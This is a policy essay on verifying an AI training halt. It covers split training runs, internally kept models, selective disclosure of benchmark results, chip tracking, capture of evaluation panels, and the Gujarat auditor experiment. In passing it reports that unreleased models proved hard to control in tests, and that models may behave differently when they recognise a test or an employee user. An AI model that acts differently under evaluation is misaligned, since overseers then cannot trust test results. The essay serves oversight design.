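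A developer can evade a compute limit by splitting a training run. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a developer could train a model for 0.9 × 10²⁴, save the weights and start a second project from them with another 0.9 × 10²⁴. Each run stays under the limit, but the final model has been trained with 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A treaty can close this gap by also counting the compute used to train any earlier models from which a model was built, though inspectors would still have to discover that the second project started from the first one's weights.

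If the agreement covers only released models, a developer can avoid testing by keeping its strongest model for its own staff. A state can also move the work into a classified programme. A military exemption would make that legal, but even without one, the officials who write the state's declaration may omit the programme in good faith because they don't have clearance to know it exists.

### Models that stay inside the company

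In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Mills also reported that staff had found these models difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

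Public events support the claim, although its sources were anonymous and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills also attributes the Hugging Face attack, which Amodei cited as a reason to slow down, to unreleased models. In the replies Mills quotes, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed the gap between released and unreleased models. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

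A halt agreement that required tests only before release would exempt some models because their developers thought them too dangerous to release. It would also give developers a reason to keep such models internal. A company could use its strongest model to speed up its own AI research, which is one of Karnofsky's proposed tripwires, while selling a weaker model that passes every test. Many companies will hold a model back out of real caution, so an assessor shouldn't treat secrecy as proof of evasion, but it should require tests for models used internally as well as those released.

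### Choosing a score after seeing it

Developers already choose which versions of their models to show on public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, the best known in 2025, ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare anonymous answers from two models and pick the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten. A developer could publish only the score of the variant it released.

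To test how much repeated attempts could help a developer, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The margins of error for the identical copies were about 20 points either way, so chance easily explains their 17-point difference. A developer can benefit from this variation by making repeated attempts and keeping the highest score.

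LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024, and that the advantage from doing so was only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and would shrink further as new votes came in. LMArena also promised to mark some scores as provisional when a developer had tested more than ten variants at once. The study's researchers acknowledged that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, complained that LMArena's initial response had skipped the most interesting point, that companies could pick their best result and quietly withdraw the rest.

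LMArena is probably right that luck fades as a leaderboard collects more votes. But a halt decision may rest on a single round of tests, and the luck would then stay in the result. Small differences are unreliable even without hidden variants. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 claims from another leaderboard that a model was better than the one ranked just below it, and found that 391 lacked statistical support.

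If high scores could halt training, developers would want low ones. A developer with several dangerous variants of a model might need only one to pass. If the test misses a dangerous model 10% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one variant passes is 41% with five variants and 94% with 27. Real variants resemble each other, so extra attempts help less. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants distort a result about as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would. If roughly the same range held here, the developer's chance would be between 41% and 86%.

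Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. An assessor should keep a record of failures too, but that won't help if the developer can run the same test privately and submit only a variant that passed. The assessor would therefore also need some questions that developers have never seen.

The version on a leaderboard may not be the one that people use. When Meta's Maverick model reached second place in April 2025, users were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report from that spring, cited TechCrunch's explanation that Meta might have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". A developer facing a halt could do the opposite and submit a version that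 is worse at the dangerous task than the one its engineers use.

### What silence reveals

Test results can be verified, so a developer can't invent a good score, but it can withhold a bad one. Two economists separately worked out how people should react to such withholding. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied sellers who know how good their products are. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, concluded that buyers should expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

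Suppose each developer has a safety score that is equally likely to be anything from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe). If only developers with scores above 0.9 publish them, the silent ones average 0.45. Any silent developer with a score above 0.45 would then look safer by publishing. Once they do, the remaining silent developers average only 0.225, so those above 0.225 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain from publishing. An assessor that understood it could learn every score without forcing any developer to reveal one.

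Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained why company managers nevertheless keep quiet. Investors can't be sure that a manager has anything to disclose, and a manager with no information can't prove it. Investors therefore can't tell whether a silent manager is withholding bad news or has no news. An AI developer may also have no results to disclose, because it hasn't run a test yet or the test didn't work.

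Now let the developer have results with probability 0.8. It publishes any score above some cut-off T and hides any score below it. At the cut-off it gains nothing either way, so T must equal the average score of the silent developers. These are the 20% with no results, whose models average 0.5, and a further share of 0.8T with hidden results, whose models average T/2. So

T = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8T × T/2) / (0.2 + 0.8T),

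which simplifies to 4T² + 2T − 1 = 0 and gives T ≈ 0.309. Developers with results hide the worst 31% of them.

A developer's silence is still a bad sign, because 55% of silent developers are hiding something, but the assessor can't tell which ones. If the assessor scores every silent developer's model at 0.309, it can be sure it isn't being too generous on average. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* cites a result that no other pattern of withholding would give the silent group a lower average.

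| Chance that the developer has results | Results it hides | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Worst 41% | 29% |
| 80% | Worst 31% | 55% |
| 90% | Worst 24% | 68% |
| 95% | Worst 18% | 78% |
| 99% | Worst 9% | 90% |
| 100% | None | None are silent |

The share of results that developers can hide falls slowly as fewer of them can honestly say they have none. Even if only one developer in a hundred could honestly say so, the others could still hide the worst 9% of their results, which may cover every model that matters for a halt.

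The consequences are worse when the assessor can only halt training or let it continue. If it halts training whenever the expected score is below 0.25, developers with scores below 0.25 withhold them. The developers who report nothing, including those with no results, average about 0.31, so the assessor lets them all continue and no model with a failing score is stopped. With a stricter pass mark of 0.4, the developers who report nothing average about 0.32 and the assessor halts them all, but 38% of those it halts had no results to report.

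Requiring developers to publish every result would not solve this and might make it worse, because a developer that expected a bad result could choose not to test. Developers should be required to test by a fixed date. If the assessor then treats a missing result as a failing one, a developer gains nothing by claiming not to know how its model would perform.

Disclosure may also do harm, since a detailed result can give away trade secrets or help someone misuse the model. In a model by Robert Verrecchia that Smith describes, harm to the discloser has a similar effect to uncertainty about who has results. If publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 0.1 from its score, it will hide a result in the worst 20% even when everyone knows it has run the test. Some companies still volunteer bad news, and Smith suggests they may want a reputation for honesty or fear being sued for staying silent.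 Legal liability for withholding a dangerous result could give AI developers the same fear.

All this assumes that the assessor is as suspicious as it should be. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and a receiver had to guess it. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate. Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

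Senders' expectations of receivers were also accurate on average, and those who expected receivers to be trusting withheld more. In the example where developers have results 80% of the time, an assessor that assumed models with no reported score averaged 0.5 would encourage developers to hide every score below 0.5. The unreported models would then average only 0.33.

A professional assessor should be harder to fool than a subject in a laboratory experiment, but would get much less feedback, because it would seldom learn what a developer had withheld except after an accident. The safest course is to decide in advance how to treat missing results, so that nobody has to judge how suspicious to be of a particular company.

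### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors learned in 1991 that a country can correctly declare some of its nuclear material while hiding a weapons programme. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found no significant problems. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no routine reason to enter.

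Until then, inspectors had mainly checked whether declared material was where the state said it was. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to visit an undeclared site and had little information about where to look.

The reforms gave inspectors more ways to find what a state had not declared. In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could make special inspections, and told states to hand over designs as soon as they decided to build a nuclear facility, rather than shortly before material arrived. Inspectors began wiping surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium and plutonium, and they made more use of satellite pictures and intelligence from member states. Under the Additional Protocol of 1997, states also declare uranium mines, some research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors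 already visiting a site can enter its other buildings with as little as two hours' notice.

These changes soon helped inspectors catch a misleading declaration by North Korea, but the inspectors could not make the state correct it. North Korea had declared that it separated a small amount of plutonium once. Samples suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite pictures pointed to two undeclared waste sites. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the treaty.

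An AI agreement should copy the Additional Protocol's wider declarations and its right to inspect places beyond declared sites, but these would be harder to get from the states that matter most. The Protocol binds only states that accept it, and the five recognised nuclear powers largely choose which of their facilities to open. The United States and China hold a similar position in AI. A trained model would also be harder to detect than nuclear material, because it leaves no radioactive dust and its weights fit on a few storage drives.

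### Checking the chips behind a declaration

Chips are easier to find than models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a developer could spread a training run over many ordinary-looking sites. Inspectors could start right away by counting chips and installing cameras. Later, servers around the world could check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing the replies, since the delay shows roughly how far away it is. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its replies.

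Once the chips are located, states could require developers to report every training run above a certain amount of compute before it starts, including runs for internal or military use, and to name any earlier model whose weights the run builds on. Inspectors would need to check these reports. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and inspectors rerun some of the work at a site that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a prohibited run.

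A low threshold is safer if inspectors can enforce it, but it leaves almost no room for error in the records of chip time. On MIRI's figures, one H100 chip would take about 11,700 days to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. In a data centre with 100,000 of these chips, an unexplained 1% of chip time would be enough to complete that run in 12 days. At a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same 1% would take more than three years.

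Small sites can't be exempt either, because several groups of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run. Governments could prevent this by limiting the connections between groups. For example, Scher and Thiergart describe 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside, which could carry a chatbot's text but not the much larger flow of data needed for joint training. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. Most of the other methods need years of development, so *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes measures that governments could prepare before they decide whether to order a halt.

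### Letting the assessor choose the model

Chip records can show that a training run took place, but someone still has to choose which of the resulting checkpoints to test. The assessor should make this choice from a full list. Choosing at random would be fair but inefficient. If a developer has 20 checkpoints and only one is dangerous, testing three at random finds it 15% of the time. The assessor would do better to ask which checkpoint the developer's engineers use for their hardest work, and to check the answer against internal usage records.

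It must then confirm that the developer has supplied that version. Secure hardware could check that the weights and code in the test match those in training or deployment without revealing them to the other side. Scher and Thiergart expect simple forms of this check soon but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. Testing the right model can still give a misleading result, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The result also soon goes out of date, so the developer should have to resubmit the model after substantial further training or when it gets powerful new tools.

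### People who know what is missing

Employees can reveal a model that no inspector knows to ask about. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to work, because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. Mills's report depended entirely on people who were willing to talk. In Iraq, inspectors learned much more about the weapons programmes after August 1995. That month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of those programmes, defected to Jordan, and the Iraqi government handed over a large collection of documents.

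A large secret project is hard to keep quiet even if each person on it is unlikely to speak. If 200 people know about a hidden model and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 87%. With 50 people, it is about 40%. But if fear of prison reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of a report from the group of 200 falls to 18%.

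A classified programme can have both advantages, since few people know the whole of it and those who talk may be committing a serious crime. Whistleblowers would also probably expose more in the United States than in China, where the press is less free and the personal risk is greater. An agreement that relied on them would therefore be stricter for the more open country. Protected interviews abroad could narrow this gap. In 2002 the Security Council authorised inspectors in Iraq to hold such interviews and to help scientists leave with their families, but the inspectors made little use of this power before the war began in March 2003.

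## Capture of the expert panels that judge AI capability

Complete declarations and whistleblowers achieve little if the experts who read the evidence favour one side. The companies being assessed, or the states that appoint the assessors, can capture a panel without bribing anyone. Even honest and able experts can form a slanted panel because of who chose them, who pays them, who gives them access to the models and where they hope to work next.

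### Four routes to capture

A government that nominates an expert can pick someone who already agrees with it, so it doesn't need to give instructions. If ten honest experts' estimates of a model's danger are spread uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the lowest will average about 0.09 and the highest about 0.91. Without asking anyone to lie, a developer state can nominate the expert with the lowest estimate, and its rival can nominate the one with the highest.

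Governments can also get rid of experts they dislike. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House in a memo whether it could have Robert Watson, the outspoken chair of the UN's climate panel, replaced. The next year the United States backed Rajendra Pachauri, who beat Watson in a vote of the member governments. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a judge on the World Trade Organization's appeals body, citing rulings it disagreed with. Limiting experts to a single term would remove the pressure to please governments in order to be reappointed, though governments would still choose who gets the term.

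The best-studied route to capture is payment by the assessed party. Bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite two studies of the results. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

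An AI evaluator also depends on the developer for access to the model and for the tools and staff needed to understand it. A developer can therefore put pressure even on an evaluator that takes no money, by answering slowly or not inviting it back. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority that METR, a non-profit evaluator, has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

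Career prospects matter because the field is small and AI companies pay well. Suppose an evaluator earns $300,000 a year and could earn $1 million at an AI company. If a harsh finding makes the evaluator ten percentage points less likely to get that job, and the job would last five years, the finding costs the evaluator an average of $350,000, which is more than a year of their current salary.

Research on other professions is divided about how the prospect of a later job affects people's judgment. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, and found that those who later joined law firms defending its targets had generally been tougher, perhaps because toughness showed their skill.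 An AI company might likewise want to hire the evaluator who finds the most faults, as long as it can fix them, but it is less likely to want one whose findings stop its training.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest thing to a global assessor, but its job is to summarise existing research in an annual report, and it cannot order a halt. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. More than 2,600 people were candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Two UN agencies, ITU and UNESCO, and the UN's digital technologies office reviewed them, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40, with no more than two allowed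 from any one country.

The Assembly usually approves such lists without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". That is mainly an objection to the UN having any role, so vetting the experts more carefully would probably not have satisfied the United States.

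Ukraine's representative supported the panel but said that the expert nominated by Russia had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not reject one expert without withholding support from the other 39. Voting on each name separately would have been worse, because governments could then have rejected their rivals' best scientists. An independent check for conflicts of interest before the list reached the Assembly would have been better.

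Guterres has called the panel the first fully independent global scientific body of its kind, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Its members serve in a personal capacity, which means they should not take orders from a government, but this doesn't change who employs them. They come from companies and governments as well as universities and civil society, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre. Most will presumably return to similar jobs when their three years end.

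Governments can also influence a panel by steering its attention. China urged the panel to make capacity-building, which broadly means helping poorer countries to develop and use AI, a "core issue". The request is reasonable, but a panel that spends most of its year on capacity-building will have less time to study dangerous abilities. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. This precaution takes little effort and is useful, especially if the rules are in place before the panel has to write anything that a powerful government dislikes.

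### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which reviews evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, is organised differently. The British government commissioned it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, more than 100 independent experts wrote the second edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated representatives to an advisory panel, so governments can comment on the text, but the experts control it.

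This protects against slanted nominations better than the UN's method does, because governments' nominees do not write the conclusions. But the report is still not fully independent, because Britain's AI Security Institute houses its secretariat and needs AI companies' cooperation to test their models before release. A hostile government could cite both ties to discredit the report, even though nobody has shown that either one slanted it.

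China backed the 2026 edition, but Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to, although it had backed the first edition a year earlier. The report came out in the same month as the UN vote. The country with the strongest AI developers had now refused to support two scientific bodies, even though neither could stop a training run. An assessor with that power should expect stronger resistance, and having excellent scientists will not be enough to overcome it.

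### What government approval buys

The usual argument for involving governments is that they find it harder to dismiss conclusions they helped to write. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has 195 member governments, involves them more than almost any other scientific body. Scientists write long chapters and draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, by consensus, but the scientists can refuse any wording that contradicts the chapters.

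The process lets diplomats begin climate negotiations from findings that every government has already approved, and it gives each government officials who understand why the text says what it does. A finding on an AI model would need similar acceptance in Washington and Beijing, where officials will be inclined to attribute unwelcome results to the other side's influence.

Governments can use the same process to remove findings that embarrass them. In a 2014 open letter, the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, described how delegates cut almost 75% of the corresponding text in the summary, removing whatever made any one government uncomfortable. The full chapter survived, but the scientists, who could have blocked false statements, had no power to stop governments from deleting accurate findings from the summary.

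Governments can also approve a report's summary and later refuse to endorse the report. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

Line-by-line approval would probably work worse for an AI halt than for a climate summary, which imposes no automatic penalty on anyone. Delegates who delete a true sentence to avoid embarrassment would do much more to avoid stopping their country's largest training run. The deleted sentence might be the finding that a model crossed the threshold, and reaching consensus could take too long to avert the danger.

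Governments could get most of the benefit without that control. They could approve the panel's methods beforehand, send scientists to watch the tests, and reply in writing to a draft, while only the experts signed the finding. A state would find the result harder to dismiss if its own scientist had seen the model perform the dangerous task. The state might still dismiss the result, as the American treatment of the safety report suggests, but it could not have weakened the wording first.

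### The auditors promised in Washington

American companies have chosen a more commercial form of outside judgement. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of control:

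- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei also signed it, but called it only "a start".

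On 3 December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they aimed to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

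The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or exclude the worst risks from the audit. Another auditor warned in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that without rules, firms that do the work properly risk losing business to firms that don't. The gaps they describe are real, though both writers sell audits and would gain from stricter requirements.

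Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires, but its experience shows how hard it is to avoid capture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that the company would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive the employee-like access that Amodei had promised in September, and would publish its results. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it for money or operations.

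That kind of access gives evaluators a much better view but brings them closer to the people they judge. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he expects auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

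They also worry about Anthropic's right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei has said the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. This limit is useful, but a company that decides for itself what counts as proprietary could still remove the evidence that makes an unfavourable finding convincing. A neutral person with the right security clearance should settle disputes over redactions.

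Even a perfectly independent auditor under the accord would only check whether a company's controls work, a narrower task than deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. But a halt agreement could easily copy the accord's arrangement, with each developer choosing and paying the experts who judge its own models.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on such arrangements comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its pollution. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row.

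Everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant. Some auditors evidently sold reports without taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for some plants and not for others. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and put 233 at random into a new scheme, which ran for two years. The other 240 kept the old one. The new scheme had four parts:

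1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

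Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise checks at plants in the old scheme. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles and that 73% were just under it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors seem to have often invented figures that were low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

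Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as meeting the standard in the old scheme and about 5% in the new one. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year, which could have distorted the comparison, but Duflo and colleagues still found a fall of 19 percentage points after adjusting for this.

Some audit firms worked in both schemes at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that, in the same months, it reported more honestly when the plant could neither choose nor pay it. This is strong evidence that the incentives, rather than a few bad auditors, caused much of the dishonesty.

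Plants in the new scheme also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants improved the most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for serious violations.

The experiment cannot show which part of the scheme had the largest effect, because Duflo and colleagues tested all four together. They argue that the parts support one another. For example, if auditors were not randomly assigned to plants, they would still gain from a reputation for leniency even if engineers might check their work, because plants would hire them again. Comparisons between the two years suggest that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomize the bonus.

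### From 473 plants to six developers

Random assignment should help with AI developers too, though less than it did in Gujarat, because there are so few qualified evaluators to draw from. Suppose there are four and one is lenient. A developer free to choose would hire the lenient one every time, but under a random draw it would get that evaluator only a quarter of the time. If two different evaluators were drawn for each model, the lenient one would never work alone. But a developer would still deal with the same four organisations repeatedly, and the evaluators would need the developer's goodwill for access unless the agreement made access compulsory.

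Repeat checks are easier with so few developers. Gujarat's regulator could check only a sample of readings, but if six companies each trained three major models a year, an assessor could have a second team test all 18.

Those second tests would be harder to interpret than repeat measurements of a chimney, where two engineers using the same instruments should get similar readings. If a second team gets an AI model to do something dangerous that the first team missed, the first team may have been dishonest or just less skilled. Paying evaluators for agreement, as the Gujarat scheme did, might then teach them to run the same undemanding tests. A better scheme would pay a bonus for each dangerous ability that another team can reproduce. This would reward effort, and evaluators could not earn the bonus by inventing results.

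The tested party can also behave better during an audit. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly on the day. AI models can do something similar without anyone at the company intending it. Krywko reports that the non-profit lab Transluce found that models behave differently depending on who the user seems to be, and are somewhat more cautious with AI company employees. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who works through an employee's account may see slightly safer behaviour than the public does.

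The biggest difference between auditing textile plants and evaluating AI is how much money is at stake. An auditor who would lose $5 million if caught, and expects a 20% chance of being caught, might lie for anything over $1 million. A small textile plant couldn't pay that, but a developer facing a halt that would cost it $10 billion easily could. Even if detection were certain, the bribe would only have to exceed $5 million. An AI agreement therefore can't rely on fees and bonuses to keep evaluators honest. It needs criminal penalties for false reports, and several evaluation teams, so that a false result would require all of them to lie.

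Pooled funding is the easiest part of the scheme to copy, but the experiment offers little evidence on how to keep contributors paying, because the researchers raised the money themselves and neither the plants nor the government had to pay. In a halt agreement, the largest contributors would probably be the United States and China, and either could threaten to stop paying after a finding it disliked. UN rules are a weak deterrent, since a state loses its General Assembly vote only when its unpaid dues reach two full years of contributions. If contributors paid several years in advance, the assessor could keep working for longer after one of them stopped paying.

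Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant once it had accurate readings. The White House Accord has no comparable penalty, and without one, better audits might change little about how companies train their models.

### Rotation and its cost in expertise

Replacing assessors regularly should keep them from growing too friendly with the people they judge, but an outsider also needs to pick their successors. Under Gujarat's old audit system, auditors made up readings despite a three-year limit on their terms. The limit didn't prevent this because the plant still chose the next auditor and could choose another lenient one.

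The United States considered requiring companies to rotate their auditors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the SEC supported the idea, but the reform law of 2002 left it out. Opponents argued that a new audit firm knows too little about its client.

Later research in Italy, where listed companies have had to change audit firms regularly since 1975, gives that objection some support. Mara Cameran and colleagues found that new auditors worked about 17% more hours than usual in their first year, yet the quality of the audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later. The problem could be worse in AI, where a developer may train several generations of models while a new evaluator is still learning how the developer's systems work.

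Replacing individuals instead of whole firms may preserve more expertise. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied auditors in China, where the partner in charge of an audit must step aside after five years. Auditors made more corrections to companies' accounts in the partner's last year, probably because they knew a successor would soon look at the same books. An AI panel could get a similar effect by replacing a third of its members each year and having the newcomers retest one older model. Remaining members could teach the new ones, and nobody could count on a weak test going unnoticed.

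### Conflicts of interest, balance and dissent

A few captured members can make an otherwise honest panel miss many more dangerous models. If nine experts each judge a model correctly 70% of the time, make mistakes independently and decide by majority vote, the panel identifies 90% of dangerous models. If a developer state replaces three of them with people who always say "safe", five of the remaining six must recognise the danger, and the panel identifies only 42% of dangerous models.

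| Panel | Dangerous models identified | Safe models wrongly called dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Nine independent experts | 90% | 10% |
| Six independent, three who always say "safe" | 42% | 1% |
| Six independent, no others | 74% | 7% |
| Three independent, three who always say "safe", three who always say "dangerous" | 78% | 22% |

Excluding the three captured members raises the figure from 42% to 74%, so a smaller panel without conflicts is much better than a larger one with them. Letting the rival state add three captured members instead raises the figure to 78%, but the panel then misjudges more than a fifth of safe models. This panel looks fair because each side has three seats, but only three of its nine members are judging the evidence.

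Strict conflict-of-interest rules are hard to apply in a field this small. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the team that built the model, and most people with that experience have worked for a developer, own its shares or have friends there. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and suspects that some METR staff would fail that standard. A halt panel could let experts with conflicts explain the technology and answer questions, but keep them out of the judgement.

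Regional balance also helps. Under the UN's limit of two members per country, Americans and Chinese can fill at most four of the 40 seats, although companies from their two countries build nearly all the most advanced models. Experts from countries without a leading developer have less to lose from a halt and as much to fear from a missed trigger as anyone. But they are also less likely to have worked on such models, and a large power can put pressure on their governments through trade or aid. They should probably hold most of the seats on a halt panel, with technical staff from elsewhere running the tests.

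Captured members are easier to spot if the panel publishes dissents. When eight experts find a model dangerous and one disagrees, readers can see whether the objection rests on evidence. A lone honest member of a captured panel can warn outsiders in the same way. But signed opinions also let governments identify whom to punish, and an expert from an authoritarian state may not dare to sign one against that state's interests. World Trade Organization rules keep the individual opinions in a panel's report anonymous. Anonymity would help an AI panel too, but it would give Chinese members less protection if there were only two of them, since Beijing could suspect both.

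## Stalling and vetoing a finding

An expert panel's honest work achieves nothing if a government delays the finding until it no longer matters. After the experts assess the evidence, member states still have to vote on a determination. A state that expects to lose can try to postpone the vote and, if that fails, to vote the finding down. Postponement is easier to defend because there are often good reasons to recheck a result before stopping a project worth billions of dollars.

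### Six ways to hold up a finding

A state can start by disputing the assessor's mandate. It can argue that the agreement does not cover unreleased models, models the army uses, or the particular version chosen for testing. These arguments need no technical evidence, so lawyers can raise them before testing begins. An assessor whose mandate expires is especially vulnerable, since an opponent only has to block its renewal.

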